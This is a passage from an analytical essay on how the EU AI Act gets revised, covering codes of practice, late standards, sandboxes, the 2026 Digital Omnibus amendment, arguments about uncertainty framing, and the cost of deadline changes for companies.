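The review found one gap in the existing bans, which did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission cannot add a prohibited practice by delegated act, so only the legislators could close the gap.

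### Codes, standards and sandboxes

In principle, officials can revise the documents below the Act more quickly than the Act itself. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models worked from October 2024 to July 2025 and finished about ten weeks late. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal implementing act, so it now only has to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. That should make a revised code easier to adopt but give it less legal weight.

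Standards have been much slower. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Providers could have complied without the standards, but a provider of hiring software that had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means would have faced more legal risk and higher costs than one with a published test to follow. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of translating abstract legal requirements into software requirements and tests.

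Regulatory sandboxes are meant to produce some of the missing knowledge. In this controlled programme, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time before sale, under a plan agreed with the authority. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act. The authority sees how the requirements work on a real product, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think this practical experience could reach the Commission and lead to changes in standards or the law.

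Their account is a theoretical model, and the EU has only begun to set up sandboxes. Spain created one by royal decree in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. Other countries were supposed to have at least one running by August 2026, but the amendment moved that deadline to August 2027. The AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises.

| Instrument | Used by early December 2026? |
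|---|---|
| Delegated act changing the high-risk list | No |
| Delegated act changing the 10²⁵ threshold | No, the number is the same |
| Yearly review | Once, in May 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Yes, since 2025, but only in its first version |
| Harmonised standards | Late, which led legislators to postpone the duties |
| National sandboxes | Not yet compulsory |
| Full amendment | Yes, in July 2026 |

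The EU has therefore changed the Act by the most demanding procedure and left the quicker ones unused.

### The first amendment

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and, according to the law firm Cooley, legislators adopted the final text on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most duties for high-risk systems would have started. The process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

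The amendment was a package, and the reasons for its parts differ.

| Change | Reason the EU gave | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start 16 months later for listed uses and 12 months later for regulated products | Late standards, missing national authorities, rising costs | Cost and lack of preparation |
| Bans on generators of non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Widespread use of such systems since 2024 | New evidence of harm |
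| Companies must support AI literacy among staff but no longer ensure a sufficient level | Burden, particularly on small companies | Cost |
| Narrower definition of a safety component | The old definition risked covering too many products | Cost and legal clarity |
| Machinery leaves most of the Act's high-risk rules | Overlap with the machinery regulation | Cost |

Officials postponed the rules because they had learned that the standards would not be ready. This was new knowledge about how hard the rules would be to follow, but the recitals contain no evidence that hiring tools or credit-scoring systems had turned out to be safer than legislators believed in 2024.

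The Commission first proposed that duties for the listed uses begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators chose the fixed date instead. A conditional date would have matched the state of preparation more closely, but it would have given companies only six months' notice and required the Commission to judge when enough support was available. With a fixed date, companies know when the duties begin, even if the standards are late again.

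When a law waits for technical standards, the companies that help write those standards also gain some influence over when the law applies, and some of them benefit if duties start later. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

The bans are the clearest case of new evidence leading to a stricter rule. Legislators added them to the Commission's November proposal during the negotiations. In January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised images of women and children in large numbers, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Software for making fake nude pictures had existed since at least 2019, but now more people could cause the harm and it had become more visible. The yearly review reached the same conclusion as the legislators 13 days after the political agreement, so it can hardly have prompted the change.

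The two main changes also treat existing products differently. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, including to systems that were already on sale. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new start date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for use by public authorities, however, its provider must comply by August 2030. The European Union explains in the amendment's recitals that selling a single unit before the start date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells its hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged. Software changes often, so many systems will lose this exemption fairly soon, but others will remain exempt after the 16-month delay ends.

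### Does admitting uncertainty make revision easier?

Framing a rule around uncertainty plausibly makes it easier to revise. When a rule rests on a stated gap in knowledge, officials can tell what information would remove the reason for it. If scientists fill the gap, officials can change course without admitting a mistake. When a rule presents its categories as settled, nobody has an obvious occasion to reopen them.

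*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) argues that the Act defines terms such as "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk" as if they were stable, although researchers still contest them. This could lock Europe into concepts that are hard to revise. The paper recommends treating categories as provisional and building regular revision into policymaking. Xavier similarly recommends that public institutions state their uncertainties, review their AI rules every three or six months, and decide in advance which developments will trigger stricter controls, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this framework.

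The argument has little support in either the older record or the AI record. The EU called its bans on five hormones provisional, and they have lasted 23 years. It gave pesticide approvals expiry dates and then extended them repeatedly. The AI Act uses a computing threshold because harm is uncertain, and the threshold can be updated, but it has not changed. Legislators set the start date for the Act's high-risk duties without expressing any doubt, then changed it within two years.

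That start date suggests a better explanation. Whether a rule changes seems to depend mostly on what happens if officials do nothing, and on whether the people who would suffer from inaction can press for a decision. Thousands of companies would have come under the new duties on 2 August 2026 if nobody had acted, so the date forced a decision. The hormone bans had no such date, and an exception made the pesticide dates ineffective.

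This evidence is limited. The hormone and glyphosate cases are famous because they lasted so long, and a provisional measure lifted after a year would attract little attention. The British beef ban and the neonicotinoid restrictions show that authorities do sometimes revise precautionary rules when the evidence changes. The AI Act is also new, and a threshold that has stayed the same for two years may still be adequate.

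Uncertainty framing seems to help people who want to challenge a rule. Exporters could challenge Japan's fruit tests because Japan had claimed a provisional power and then failed to review its use. Aurelia Stiftung could challenge the glyphosate extension because Article 17 set a condition that the Commission had not checked. Someone who objects to the AI Act listing hiring as high-risk has no comparable duty to invoke, because the Commission must assess the list every year but need not justify each entry again. A review duty that a court can enforce probably helps a challenger more than a recital that admits uncertainty.

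### What flexible rules cost

Rules that change with the evidence are harder to plan for. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite surveys and studies in which legal uncertainty made companies hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared. They argue that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, and even useful, because companies, auditors and authorities need room to work out what abstract requirements mean in practice, and fixing the details too early would end that learning. This is a fair point about the long run, but the authorities and later entrants get much of the benefit, while the companies that have to comply first bear most of the burden.

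Postponement can also punish the companies that prepared. Suppose a provider of hiring software expects compliance to cost €120,000 a year to maintain, or €160,000 over 16 months. If it prepares on time and the deadline moves by 16 months, it has spent that money before it had to. If it waits and the deadline holds, it has to rush, which costs an extra €150,000. Let q be the probability that the deadline moves. Waiting is cheaper on average if:

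q × 160,000 > (1 − q) × 150,000, which means q > 0.48

In 2024, a provider that saw a one-in-five chance that the EU would postpone the deadline would have prepared for it. Now that the EU has moved the date six days before it was due to take effect, the same provider may put the chance of another postponement above one half, and wait. Each postponement therefore makes the next deadline less credible. If enough companies wait, their lack of preparation becomes a reason to postpone again.

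Changing a threshold creates a similar problem. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, a developer that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have spent much of its money on the systemic-risk duties unnecessarily. If the Commission lowered the threshold, smaller developers would suddenly have to pay for those duties. Legislators can soften such changes with notice periods or by exempting products already on sale. But an exemption keeps the products that the new evidence was about in use, and a long notice period delays protection against a harm that officials already know about.
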